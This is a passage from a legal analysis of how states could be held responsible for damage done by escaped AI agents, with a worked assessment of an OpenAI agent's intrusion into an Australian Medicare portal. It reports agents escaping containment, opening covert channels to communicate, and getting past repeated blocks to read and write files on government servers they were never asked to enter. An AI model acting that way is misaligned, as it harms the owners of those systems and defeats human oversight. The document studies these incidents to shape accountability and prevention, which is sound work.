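In practice, E should match each allegation to a state that had exclusive control of the relevant facts. Only D knows what its police did after E's alert, so an inference from D's silence is reasonable. The same is true of A's inspections of its own laboratory. But E should not ask a tribunal to infer from the attack alone that A's laboratory had poor containment, at least until hosting records or a fingerprint have ruled out the other sources.

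### Experts and secrets

In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ appointed naval experts and, when their first report was inconclusive, sent them to the Albanian coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, they had a small, blacked-out motor ship sail past a monastery where Albania had a lookout post. Observers there could see the ship and hear its engine. The experts concluded that a normal lookout must have noticed the minelaying, and the Court gave their conclusion great weight.

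A tribunal could order a similar experiment on an AI system. Court-appointed experts could rebuild the test environment, run the agent again many times, and see whether ordinary monitoring would have caught it. They would also need the model. Wijk and colleagues record that OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted its internal model, so the experiment would require the company's help or a government order.

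Each side will also bring its own experts. In *Pulp Mills*, some experts addressed the ICJ as members of the parties' legal teams. The Court said it would have been more useful to hear them as witnesses whom the other side could question. E should therefore present its AI specialists as witnesses.

Secrecy is harder to overcome, and a claimant should not count on winning because the other government has withheld documents. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. In the Srebrenica case, Serbia supplied defence council minutes with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the Court to demand the full versions, but the Court declined, although it noted the suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions.

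The company's commercial secrets give a government a weaker excuse for withholding evidence, because it can usually compel a company in its territory to disclose them. OpenAI let the investigators publicly quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. A tribunal could similarly let experts see everything and give the public a summary. This would work for trade secrets but less well for intelligence files, which few governments would show to any outsider.

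### Why Serbia paid nothing

A claimant that proves a breach may still receive no compensation. The International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but awarded Bosnia only a declaration to that effect. Compensation required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. The court would have found one only if it could conclude, with sufficient certainty, that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. Nobody had shown that Serbia's influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders would have been enough to prevent it.

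Compensation therefore depends on whether proper care would have worked, but breach does not. Bosnia's pleadings may also have weakened its case for compensation. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*, which summarises an article on the judgment, notes that Bosnia had not explicitly asked for compensation for the failure to prevent. Its claim for full compensation assumed that Serbia was responsible for the genocide itself. E should ask for compensation specifically for A's failure to supervise, in case its wider claims fail.

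Causation may be easier to prove for runaway AI than for Srebrenica, because engineers can test whether a precaution would have worked. If an agent reached a hospital's computers through an internet connection that should not have existed, closing the connection would almost certainly have contained it. But it is much harder to prove that a different training method would have produced a better-behaved agent.

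The Hugging Face reports contain evidence for both sides on causation. A heading in OpenAI's technical report states that the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial services would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and her colleagues also think the safeguards OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they did not investigate this. But the agents found several ways to communicate, and used one of them about five hours before they set up the main message board. A respondent could therefore argue that if one route had been blocked, the agents would have used another. To meet this argument, the claimant should rely on a precaution that would have worked whatever route the agents chose, such as a monitor that ends the run.

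Delay is usually easier to link to damage than poor prevention is. Suppose E warned A on 5 March, and A waited until 9 March to order the company to cut off the agent, which was still running on the company's own model. A tribunal could be nearly certain that a prompt order would have prevented the damage done in those four days. E should therefore record its losses day by day and claim for that period separately.

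### Uganda and the occupied district

Ugandan troops fought in the eastern Congo from 1998 to 2003 and occupied the district of Ituri. In 2005, the ICJ held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' crimes and, in Ituri, for its lack of vigilance in preventing crimes by others, including rebel groups acting on their own account. Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not agree on reparations, so the Court had to decide them.

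Uganda relied on the Srebrenica judgment to argue that the Congo had to prove that crimes by third parties would not have happened if Uganda had done its duty. The Court held instead that, because Uganda had occupied Ituri, it had to show that its failure did not cause a particular injury there, or else owe reparation. Outside Ituri, the Congo still had the burden of proof, and it got nothing for the acts of rebel groups that Uganda neither controlled nor had a duty to watch.

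A claimant in an AI case would want to rely on the Ituri rule. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* reads the Court as deducing the burden of proof from the nature of Uganda's duty of vigilance. On that reading, the rule might apply to any state with such a duty. A government also has firmer control over a laboratory at home than an occupier has over a war zone.

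The state of origin probably has the better argument, though. The Court distinguished the Srebrenica case expressly because Ituri was under occupation, and *Corfu Channel* is direct authority that control of territory does not shift the burden. The claimant's best reply is that the Court also said in 2022 that the required causal link may vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the injury. A tribunal that wanted to help the claimant could use that remark to accept a less certain link without shifting the burden.

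Even with the burden of proof in its favour in Ituri, the Congo received only $325 million of the more than $11.3 billion it had claimed: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. The Court awarded these as global sums, meaning one figure for a whole category of harm, within the range the evidence suggested. The Congo did not have to name every victim. It had claimed for 180,000 civilian deaths, and the Court estimated that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000.

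Global sums would suit a case where an agent damages thousands of small businesses at once, but they can mean lower compensation. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted weaker proof from both sides and reduced its awards to allow for the uncertainty. The ICJ rejected the Congo's $5.7 billion claim for damage to its economy as a whole because the Congo had not shown a sufficient link to Uganda's conduct. A state that blames a runaway agent for slower economic growth would probably fail for the same reason.

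### Damage with many contributors

Greenhouse gases from every country mix in the atmosphere, so nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Several states argued that this made claims over climate damage impossible. In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ replied that the usual causal test is flexible enough for such claims. It separated the question of whether climate change caused the event from the question of how far the damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states. The link is more tenuous than with a local source of pollution, but a court can still look for it case by case.

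The same two steps work for AI. E would first have to show that the agent, not a human hacker or a faulty update, disabled the hospital's records, and then how much of the damage came from a particular government's failure. The second step should usually be easier than it is for climate damage, because only a few governments had a part in the agent's route and each attack leaves a trail to particular machines. If sixty countries hosted copies, E could use those trails to find the few whose machines attacked it.

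The opinion does not settle how much E would recover, because the Court was answering a general question and did not apply its test to any actual damage.

### Whether the system's autonomy breaks the chain

A state of origin may argue that an unpredictable machine's choice to attack the hospital, rather than any lapse by officials, caused the damage. International courts have rejected similar arguments when the intervening choice was human. Albania had to pay for damage from mines that unknown people had laid in the Corfu Channel. Rebels in Ituri decided for themselves whom to kill, yet Uganda owed reparation unless it could show that its own failure had not caused the injury. In the Srebrenica case, Serbia avoided compensation because of doubt about whether its efforts would have prevented the killings, not because the killers had acted of their own will.

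The duty of prevention exists to protect other states from acts that the state of origin does not itself commit. If every such act broke the chain of causation, a breach of the duty could never lead to compensation. In the *Naulilaa* arbitration between Portugal and Germany, the arbitrators thought it unfair to make a victim bear damage merely because there were intermediate links in the chain, if the wrongdoer had foreseen that damage.

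The agent's autonomy could still help the respondent, A, on foreseeability. A need not have foreseen the agent's exact method, but it must have been able to foresee that kind of damage. Damage to a network that an agent has broken into now meets this test. A run on a foreign bank might not, if it started because an agent published a false rumour while pursuing an unrelated task.

Unpredictability is a bigger problem when a tribunal asks what would have happened if the state had taken proper care, because an agent that tries hundreds of routes might have escaped anyway. This is a question of probability, so it is better for the tribunal to estimate how likely escape would have been than to treat the agent's autonomy as a defence.

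### A share of the loss

Suppose A never required its laboratories to check their test environments. Experts agree that the company's agents had a 10% chance of escaping in a given year and the checks would have cut this to 4%. An agent escapes and causes $50 million of damage in E.

Imagine 100 laboratories in the same position. Without checks, about ten of them have an escape. With checks, about four would. Neglect is therefore behind six of the ten escapes:

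- (10% − 4%) ÷ 10% = 60%

Nobody can tell whether E's escape was one of the six. If E asks for a proportionate share, it claims 60% of its loss, or $30 million, because there is a 60% chance that A's neglect caused the escape. A might answer that it owes only 6%, since its neglect added six percentage points of risk, but that figure is the added chance of an escape, and the escape has already happened.

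The rule a tribunal chose would matter a great deal.

| Rule | E receives | All ten victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| Near certainty, as in the Srebrenica case | Nothing | Nothing |
| More likely than not, common in domestic courts | $50 million | $500 million |
| Proportionate share | $30 million | $300 million |
| Burden on the respondent, as in Ituri | $50 million, unless A proves that checks would not have stopped this escape | Up to $500 million |

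Neglect caused six escapes at $50 million each, and only the proportionate share makes careless states pay exactly that $300 million. It also avoids a sudden drop to zero compensation when neglect causes half of escapes or fewer. If the checks would have cut the risk only to 6%, neglect would have caused 40% of escapes, and E would get nothing under the "more likely than not" rule but $20 million under the proportionate one.

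This method depends on figures nobody has. If the experts agreed only that the risk with checks was between 2% and 8%, E's share could be anything from $10 million to $40 million. The arithmetic also assumes that the checks would have prevented some escapes without causing any others.

The ICJ did not reason this way in either of its leading cases. In the Srebrenica case it treated the causal link as either proven or not, and awarded Bosnia no fraction of its loss. In *Armed Activities*, the Congo claimed 45% of certain damage that several parties had caused, and the Court found that this figure had "no basis in law or in fact". That ruling weakens E less than it seems to, because the 45% was the share of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence and did not measure what Uganda's wrongs had changed. Global sums do not solve the problem either, because the Court uses them when it is sure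 that the wrongful act caused an injury and unsure only of its extent.

Other international bodies have been more receptive to claims based on a lost chance. In *Goddi v. Italy* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights compensated a man for the "loss of real opportunities" to defend himself after his lawyer was absent from his appeal. In *E. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2002), which concerned child abuse that social services failed to stop, the court held that a state can be responsible if it neglected measures that had a real prospect of changing the outcome. The victims did not have to prove that those measures would have stopped the abuse. Arbitrators in *Sapphire* (1963) compensated an oil company for losing its chance to find oil in Iran, and a tribunal in *Bilcon v. Canada* awarded investors $7 million in 2019 for losing the chance of a fair environmental review.

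These rulings support the idea but do not settle E's claim. Most concern a lost chance of gaining something, and the child abuse case rested on a state's duty to people in its own territory. E should describe its injury as the loss of the chance to avoid the harm, and ask for full compensation first and the proportionate share as an alternative. A tribunal would have good reason to agree, because requiring near certainty about causation would let a government neglect a laboratory and never pay for an escape, provided some escapes would have happened anyway.

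### Several negligent states

The agent would not have escaped if A had supervised its laboratory, and the damage would have stopped earlier if D had acted on the alert. Suppose E lost $20 million before D could have acted and $30 million afterward. A could owe the whole $50 million because its failure led to all of the loss, but D could owe no more than the later $30 million. Although both A and D could owe that $30 million, E cannot collect it twice.

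The ICJ's statements leave room for dispute about whether A should pay full compensation. In *Armed Activities*, it recalled that a single state may have to make full reparation for damage with several causes, and cited *Corfu Channel*. In that case it had ordered Albania to pay £843,947 of the £875,000 that Britain claimed, with no reduction for the role of the unknown minelayers. *Armed Activities* added that a court should divide the responsibility in other situations, but gave no rule for deciding when to do so. Full reparation seems the better answer when nobody can separate one state's contribution from another's, because otherwise the victim would lose compensation over the uncertainty.

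Causation is harder to prove when either of two failures would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose that the agent could have escaped through A's laboratory or through B's unguarded data centre, and that either government, acting alone, would have blocked only one route. Each can then truthfully say that the harm would have happened even if it had done everything right. If a tribunal accepted this argument from both, E would recover nothing even though both governments were careless.

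The Srebrenica judgment rules out this excuse only for breach. For compensation, a claimant has to rely on the Court's 2022 statement that concurrent causes do not by themselves relieve a state of its duty to make reparation. E should therefore ask the tribunal to consider what would have happened if both governments had taken proper care. The answer is clear, and the tribunal could hold each government liable for the full loss, with E recovering no more than that in total, or order each to pay half.

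## Seeking redress and deterring irreversible catastrophe

A state that breaches its duty of prevention immediately owes the affected state a remedy, even if no court orders one. Obtaining that remedy is harder, because no international court can hear a case against a state without its consent and nobody can force a powerful state to pay. A state that expects never to pay has less reason to take precautions.

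### What the responsible state owes

The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the International Law Commission's rules on remedies. The responsible state must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing and, if circumstances require, guarantee that it will not happen again. It must also make full reparation, through restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation (paying for financial loss that restitution does not repair) and satisfaction (such as an apology or an admission).

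Some of this is impossible if nobody can recall the copies of an AI system. A state owes restitution only to the extent that it is materially possible and its burden is not out of all proportion to its benefit. The state must compensate for any damage that restitution does not repair. The table continues the example of state A, whose laboratory developed the agent, and state E, whose hospital the agent attacked.

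| Remedy | Agent still on its developer's servers | Copies running in other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Cessation | A orders the company to cut the agent off | A stops further escapes and helps other states find copies, but cannot end the harm alone |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Binding rules on test environments, with inspections | The same, and perhaps a pause on similar models until outsiders have checked their containment |
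| Restitution | Restoring the hospital's records and deleting stolen data | Mostly impossible, beyond repairing E's systems |
| Compensation | Repairs, lost income and the treatment of injured patients | Also the cost of searching for copies, perhaps for years |
| Satisfaction | An admission or apology | An admission, with a full account of how the system escaped |

A must keep doing what it reasonably can about the copies even after it starts supervising the laboratory properly, because the breach lasts as long as the harm does and, under article 29, a breach does not end the underlying duty. If the hospital ignored a warning, article 39 reduces what E can recover.

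Guarantees of non-repetition are probably the most valuable remedy for AI because they shape future conduct, but courts grant them sparingly. In 2015 the ICJ found that Nicaragua had dug two channels on disputed land in breach of the Court's earlier order, yet it saw no need for such guarantees, according to the judgment's headnote on Open Casebook. E should therefore specify the inspection rules it wants and show that AI systems have repeatedly escaped from A's laboratories.

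### What Costa Rica recovered

In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), the International Court of Justice decided how much Nicaragua owed for damaging a wetland that both countries had claimed and the Court had awarded to Costa Rica. Nicaragua had sent in troops, felled close to 300 trees and cleared 6.19 hectares. Costa Rica asked for about $6.7 million plus interest, including $2.9 million for environmental damage. The Court rejected both sides' methods of valuing that damage and awarded $120,000 based on an overall estimate, plus $2,708 for restoration. With expenses and interest, the total was $378,890.59, about 5% of the claim. The case had taken more than seven years by the time Nicaragua paid on 8 March 2018, a date recorded by ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups.

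The Court refused compensation for the ordinary salaries of officials who dealt with the incursion, and would have covered only extra pay or extra staff. E could therefore recover the cost of outside technicians but not the ordinary salaries of its permanent cyber team. The Court awarded the full $15,804 for a satellite report that documented the damage, but nothing for flights whose logs did not show who was on board. It also cut a flight that Costa Rica had counted as 11.6 hours to the 4.6 hours in the log. Uncertainty about the extent of damage did not rule out an award, since the Court was willing to approximate.

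The small sum mostly reflects a small wetland and weak evidence of expenses, so it does not prove that the Court would award as little after a disaster. The greater problem for deterrence is the Court's statement that compensation should not be punitive. A state that is caught pays only for the damage it caused, not for carelessness that happened to cause no harm.

Few states obtain compensation. A case note, *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, counts the judgment as only the third in which the ICJ had awarded it. No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, although the fallout crossed much of Europe. The Soviet Union had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and governments with reactors of their own may not have wanted the precedent. Yet when a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed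 about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. A treaty already made states liable, without proof of fault, for damage their space objects cause on the ground. This comparison is the best argument for a similar treaty on AI, although the Soviet Union could easily afford the satellite payment.

### Courts, arbitrators and consent

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. They can do this for a single case, in a treaty that refers disputes to the Court, or through standing declarations by both states. Bosnia could sue over Srebrenica because the Genocide Convention refers disputes to the Court, but no widely ratified AI treaty does.

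| State | Standing acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction |
|---|---|
| United States | None since 1986. It withdrew after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case about the contras. |
| China | None since 1972 |
| France | None since 1974. It withdrew after Australia and New Zealand sued over its nuclear tests. |
| United Kingdom | Yes, but not for disputes with current or former Commonwealth members, and a claimant must give six months' notice |
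| Germany and Japan | Yes, with exceptions |

A claim against the United States or China, which host most leading laboratories, would therefore usually need that government's agreement. A state might agree if it expected to win or wanted to repair a relationship.

Arbitration also depends on consent, but the parties can choose the arbitrators, the rules and how much to keep secret, which suits a dispute over a company's AI model. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitrate over the Trail smelter, and Britain paid the $15.5 million that arbitrators awarded over the *Alabama*. In both cases, the governments had strong reasons to stay on good terms. Consent given years in advance is less reliable. China had accepted compulsory arbitration under the law of the sea convention, but it refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case in 2013 and rejected the award.

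Winning does not guarantee payment either. Nicaragua paid Costa Rica within five weeks, but Albania did not settle the *Corfu Channel* debt until the 1990s. The Security Council can enforce the ICJ's judgments, but any of its five permanent members can veto an attempt to do so. The United States vetoed one in 1986, after losing to Nicaragua.

### Orders and opinions before judgment

While a case is pending, the ICJ can order provisional measures, which are binding, if there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm and a plausible basis for its jurisdiction. E could ask the Court to order A to keep a dangerous model offline until the case is decided.

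The Court can act quickly. In 1999, one day after Germany applied, it told the United States to delay the execution of a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, though Costa Rica waited 110 days for its order in 2011. The United States executed LaGrand anyway, and Nicaragua dug its two new channels despite the 2011 order. The Court then allowed Costa Rica to protect the wetland itself, and Costa Rica built a dyke and later recovered part of the cost. Even an order that a state ignores can therefore support the victim's own protective measures and a later claim for their cost.

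An advisory opinion needs no consent from the states concerned. The General Assembly could ask whether the duty of prevention covers harm done through computer networks, and whether a state must assess a model that may replicate itself. The opinion would not award victims anything, but it would make it harder for any government to claim that the law was unclear. It would also take time, as the climate opinion took 28 months. A request from the wrong body could fail. In 1996 the Court refused to answer a question about nuclear weapons from the World Health Organization because the subject lay outside the organisation's work. The Court could also answer narrowly and leave claimants worse off than before.

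### Countermeasures

An injured state can also act on its own. A countermeasure is an act that would normally breach the injured state's obligations to the responsible state, but that the law excuses because it aims to make that state stop the wrong or repair the harm. The International Law Commission distinguishes this from retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful conduct such as ending voluntary aid. E should start with retorsion. If no trade agreement prevents it, E's ministries could lawfully stop buying AI services from A's companies, even if A turned out to have been careful.

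Countermeasures are riskier because E becomes the wrongdoer if a tribunal later finds that A met its duty. They must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and should be reversible as far as possible. In 1997 the ICJ found that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was a disproportionate response to Hungary's breach of a treaty. Before taking countermeasures, E must call on A to comply, then give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps such as freezing assets before A moves them.

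E also cannot use countermeasures against a state that did nothing wrong. Suppose a copy is running in state F, whose police are doing all they can. If E's technicians disabled the machine remotely, E's only defence would probably be necessity under article 25. Under that defence, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm F's own essential interests. E might still owe F compensation for damage to the machine. Asking F for permission is much safer if there is time.

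A small country's countermeasures would put little pressure on the United States or China, so it matters whether other states may join in. In 2000 the Commission's special rapporteur, James Crawford, supported letting them do so, and the Commission provisionally agreed. A few influential governments objected, and article 54 leaves the question open. States had already done this. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, several Western countries suspended the Polish airline's landing rights without giving the notice their treaties required. In 1982, at Britain's request, European Community members and others banned Argentine imports over Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands.

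Those cases concerned repression and invasion, and nobody has taken collective countermeasures over careless supervision of a company. Governments also disagree about using them against cyber operations, which Estonia endorsed and France rejected in 2019. An adviser should tell E's allies to limit themselves to retorsion, which they may use together without this legal doubt.

### The deterrence inequality

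Suppose a state cares only about the compensation it may have to pay. It will take a precaution only if

- cost of the precaution < fall in risk × damage × chance of being made to pay

Take a precaution that costs $2 billion and cuts the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $10 billion of harm on average, five times its cost. If the state has a 1% chance of being made to pay, its own side of the calculation looks like this:

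- 0.1% × $10 trillion × 1% = $0.1 billion

The state would spend $2 billion to save an expected $0.1 billion, so it does nothing. The precaution would be worth taking only if the chance of payment reached 20%.

Even that assumes the state could pay. If it could raise at most $500 billion, its expected bill with certain enforcement would be 0.1% × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is still far below the cost of the precaution.

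Compensation works better for ordinary harm than for irreversible catastrophe. Checks that cut the chance of a $50 million intrusion from 10% to 4% prevent $3 million of damage on average. If the checks cost $1 million, a state has reason to require them once its chance of having to pay for an intrusion that occurs exceeds one in three. A chance that high is optimistic today, but a treaty could achieve it.

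The main objection to this argument is that states also suffer from the disasters they cause. The American economy is about a quarter of the world's. If a quarter of the $10 trillion in damage fell on the United States, the precaution would save it $2.5 billion at home and be worth taking even without any foreign claim. The argument is therefore weaker than it first appears when applied to the largest AI states. It is stronger when applied to a small country that hosts a laboratory or data centre and would bear perhaps 1% of the loss.

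Self-interest may still fail to motivate precaution in a large state. Officials who expect a rival to build the same system may believe that their precaution reduces the risk by much less than 0.1 points. The cost of precaution also falls in this year's budget, while the disaster would probably happen under another government, if at all.

### Where compensation fails altogether

If a runaway system killed everyone, no claimant or court would remain, and the responsible state would pay nothing however large the damage. It would also pay nothing after a disaster that left governments unable to function. In a less extreme disaster, the responsible state might itself be a victim and have nothing to pay with, so the prospect of owing compensation would deter it little more than the prospect of the disaster itself.

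*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, where an accident could also cause more harm than any industry could compensate. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the amount of insurance the industry can obtain. The paper points out that the cap speeds up payment to victims but does not reduce the possible harm. The law has to influence states before a catastrophe happens.

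### Making states pay attention earlier

A damaged reputation can hurt a state that no court can reach. But if the damage comes only after the disaster, the same arithmetic applies, and in the $2 billion example the loss of reputation would have to be worth about $1.9 trillion to change the decision. Reputational penalties are more useful for conduct that happens often, such as refusing an inspection. Even then, they may not outweigh competitive pressure. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that industry leaders called for a six-month pause in AI development in March 2023, but none followed.

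**Domestic courts.** Victims can sue the company in its home courts without any government's consent. They generally cannot sue A itself in E's courts because states have immunity there. Hugging Face's chief executive said in July 2026 that his company would not sue for the time being. The news agency AFP reported, in an article republished by The Straits Times, that experts saw more potential in a civil claim than in a criminal case. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken in, but the law treats an AI agent very differently.

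A company cannot necessarily defend itself by showing that its rivals test models the same way. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court found the omission negligent because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) goes further and proposes the strict liability that American law imposes on blasting with dynamite, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this for activities that threaten physical harm, whereas the 2026 intrusions mainly exposed data.

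Foreign victims may struggle to use these courts. After the Bhopal gas leak, an American judge sent the victims' cases against Union Carbide back to India, where the government claimed about $3 billion and settled for $470 million in 1989. A company's assets also limit what anyone can recover.

**Punitive damages for near misses.** Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a small accident reveals a risk of one too large to compensate. Suppose a way of testing agents has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million intrusion and a 0.001% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster:

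- expected cost of the disaster: 0.001% × $1 trillion = $10 million a year
- punitive damages needed for each intrusion: $10 million ÷ 1% = $1 billion

The company would then face the cost of the disaster while it could still pay and somebody could still sue. This is the only form of compensation here that deals directly with the problem of extinction. Its weakness is that no court could establish the 0.001% figure with confidence. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they are twenty times. The ICJ would not award them at all, so legislatures would have to create the remedy.

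A state could require laboratories to carry insurance before they run dangerous tests. The UN's 2006 principles on allocating loss already recommend that operators have financial security and be liable without proof of fault. Insurers have a reason to check laboratories before harm occurs, and Kierans and colleagues report that nuclear insurers increasingly look at how operators govern themselves, beyond the legal minimum. But insurers have little experience pricing the risk of an AI escape, and would cap cover well below the cost of a catastrophe.

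A state can breach its obligations by skipping an assessment or failing to give notice, even if no harm results. These failures are far more common than disasters, so a state that neglects its AI laboratories is much more likely to face a claim over such a failure than over a disaster.

The best precedent for suing over a danger is the *Nuclear Tests* litigation. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the ICJ ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory. France refused to appear and went on testing. It then announced that it would test underground, and in 1974 the Court held that there was nothing left to decide. The case added to the political pressure on France, though it is unclear how much it contributed to the change.

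Under article 48, any state that is not itself injured may still invoke a breach of an obligation owed to the international community as a whole. It can ask for an end to the breach, guarantees against repetition, and reparation for the victims, but not money for itself. In 2014 the ICJ ordered Japan to revoke its Antarctic whaling permits in a case that Australia brought without claiming any injury. Japan left the whaling commission five years later, which suggests that a state may comply with an order and then leave the treaty that the order enforced.

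In its climate opinion, the Court held that states owe everyone a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A claimant could argue the same for an AI system that could copy itself into any country, but the argument would be weak for an intrusion into one hospital. The claimant would still need A's consent to the Court's jurisdiction.

### Tools for before and after the harm

| Tool | Before harm | After harm |
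|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion | Useful, if states ask years ahead | Can clarify the law for later claims |
| Claim over a missed assessment or notice | Useful where a court has jurisdiction | Also useful as evidence of poor care |
| Provisional measures | Useful if the danger is urgent and a case is pending | Can limit further damage |
| Retorsion | Available at any time | Available at any time |
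| Countermeasures | Only if the state has already breached a duty, such as notification | Available, if the injured state can show a breach |
| Compulsory insurance | Useful, through insurers' checks | Pays up to the limit of the policy |
| Domestic liability | Some effect, stronger with punitive damages | Pays up to the company's means |
| Compensation between states | Some effect for ordinary harm, almost none for catastrophe | Slow, and requires consent and proof |
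| Restitution | None | Small once copies have spread |

States that fear an irreversible escape should therefore put most of their effort into the tools that work early. The obstacle to using the strongest of these is jurisdiction. A narrow treaty might remove it by letting a tribunal decide quickly whether a party had skipped an assessment, refused an inspection or failed to give notice, and order that party to correct the lapse. The tribunal could not award compensation. The United States and China might refuse even that, though they would be accepting much less than open-ended liability for a $10 trillion disaster, and each would gain the right to complain about the other's laboratories before anything escaped.

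## A worked assessment of the Medicare portal intrusion

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion a few weeks later, it plainly crossed a border and reached a government's computers, which makes it a good test case for the eight questions. On the public evidence, a claim by Australia against the United States would probably fail, mainly because the agent did little damage.

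### The intrusion and the email

The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines. It ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public ones, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body, then turned to the Medicare portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the agent had met repeated blocks and found a way around them. Although nobody had asked it to break in, it read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

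| Australian Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion, after a review of past agent runs. |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails the mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later. |
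| 14 September | They start to test whether the weakness is real. |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which leads on cyber security. |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear of it, nine days after the email. |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the intrusion. |

Some accounts date the intrusion to 18 June and others to 19 June. Both are right, because 4 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra was 11 a.m. on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Albanese counted 84 days between the intrusion and the email because he used the American date for the intrusion and the Australian date for the email. Using either country's dates for both gives 83 days. The Associated Press story *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026)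 gives 18 July, which must be a mistake because Albanese said June.

OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. The company disclosed that its model had read internal program files and settings and created a small test file. It reported no evidence that the model had taken patient records or kept its access. Anyone skimming the email could have taken it for a bug report of the kind outside researchers send to such mailboxes. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

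OpenAI could have told the government more easily when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in California about a week before the email. Its security team had recorded the intrusion by then, though this does not show that Altman knew.

### Australia's response

Albanese complained to Altman by phone and set up a taskforce. Under the *Terms of Reference* from the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), the review was to cover reporting duties, information-sharing within government and whether existing offences were adequate. A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in October, and the company admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. They acknowledged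 that they currently decided for themselves whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. It plans an AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties, and is considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Albanese announced mandatory reporting, but the review recommended only that the government "consider" a time-bound reporting duty, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

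The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. Almost 100 pages of papers were tabled later, on 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

### Whether a rule covers this harm

Each step below is met if the public evidence supports Australia, not met if it supports the United States, and unknown if the facts or the law leave it open.

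The United States qualifies as a state of origin because OpenAI, an American company, developed and ran the model. Even if the agent's servers were abroad, the United States could regulate the company's domestic supervision of its agents.

It is unclear whether any rule covers the harm. The duty of prevention is a poor fit because the harm was not physical. *Corfu Channel* is a better basis, but it requires an act contrary to Australia's rights. Australia's best argument is that the agent not only viewed information but also wrote files to a government server without permission. The United States would answer that it has never accepted such a rule for computer networks, and that entering a statistics website does not violate sovereignty.

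Australia's own earlier statements do not help it much. In 2017 it published the position that a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and can stop it. The agent had finished within about an hour, and there is no public evidence that any American official knew of the intrusion.

### Whether the harm was significant

This step is not met. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, not patients' records, and the government has since published the data the agent took.

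Australia could point to the cost of its response, which included closing the portal, moving the data to more secure systems, running a forensic investigation and ordering a review of old technology across government. It could also argue that any intrusion into a government's computers is significant, because officials cannot know at first what an intruder has altered.

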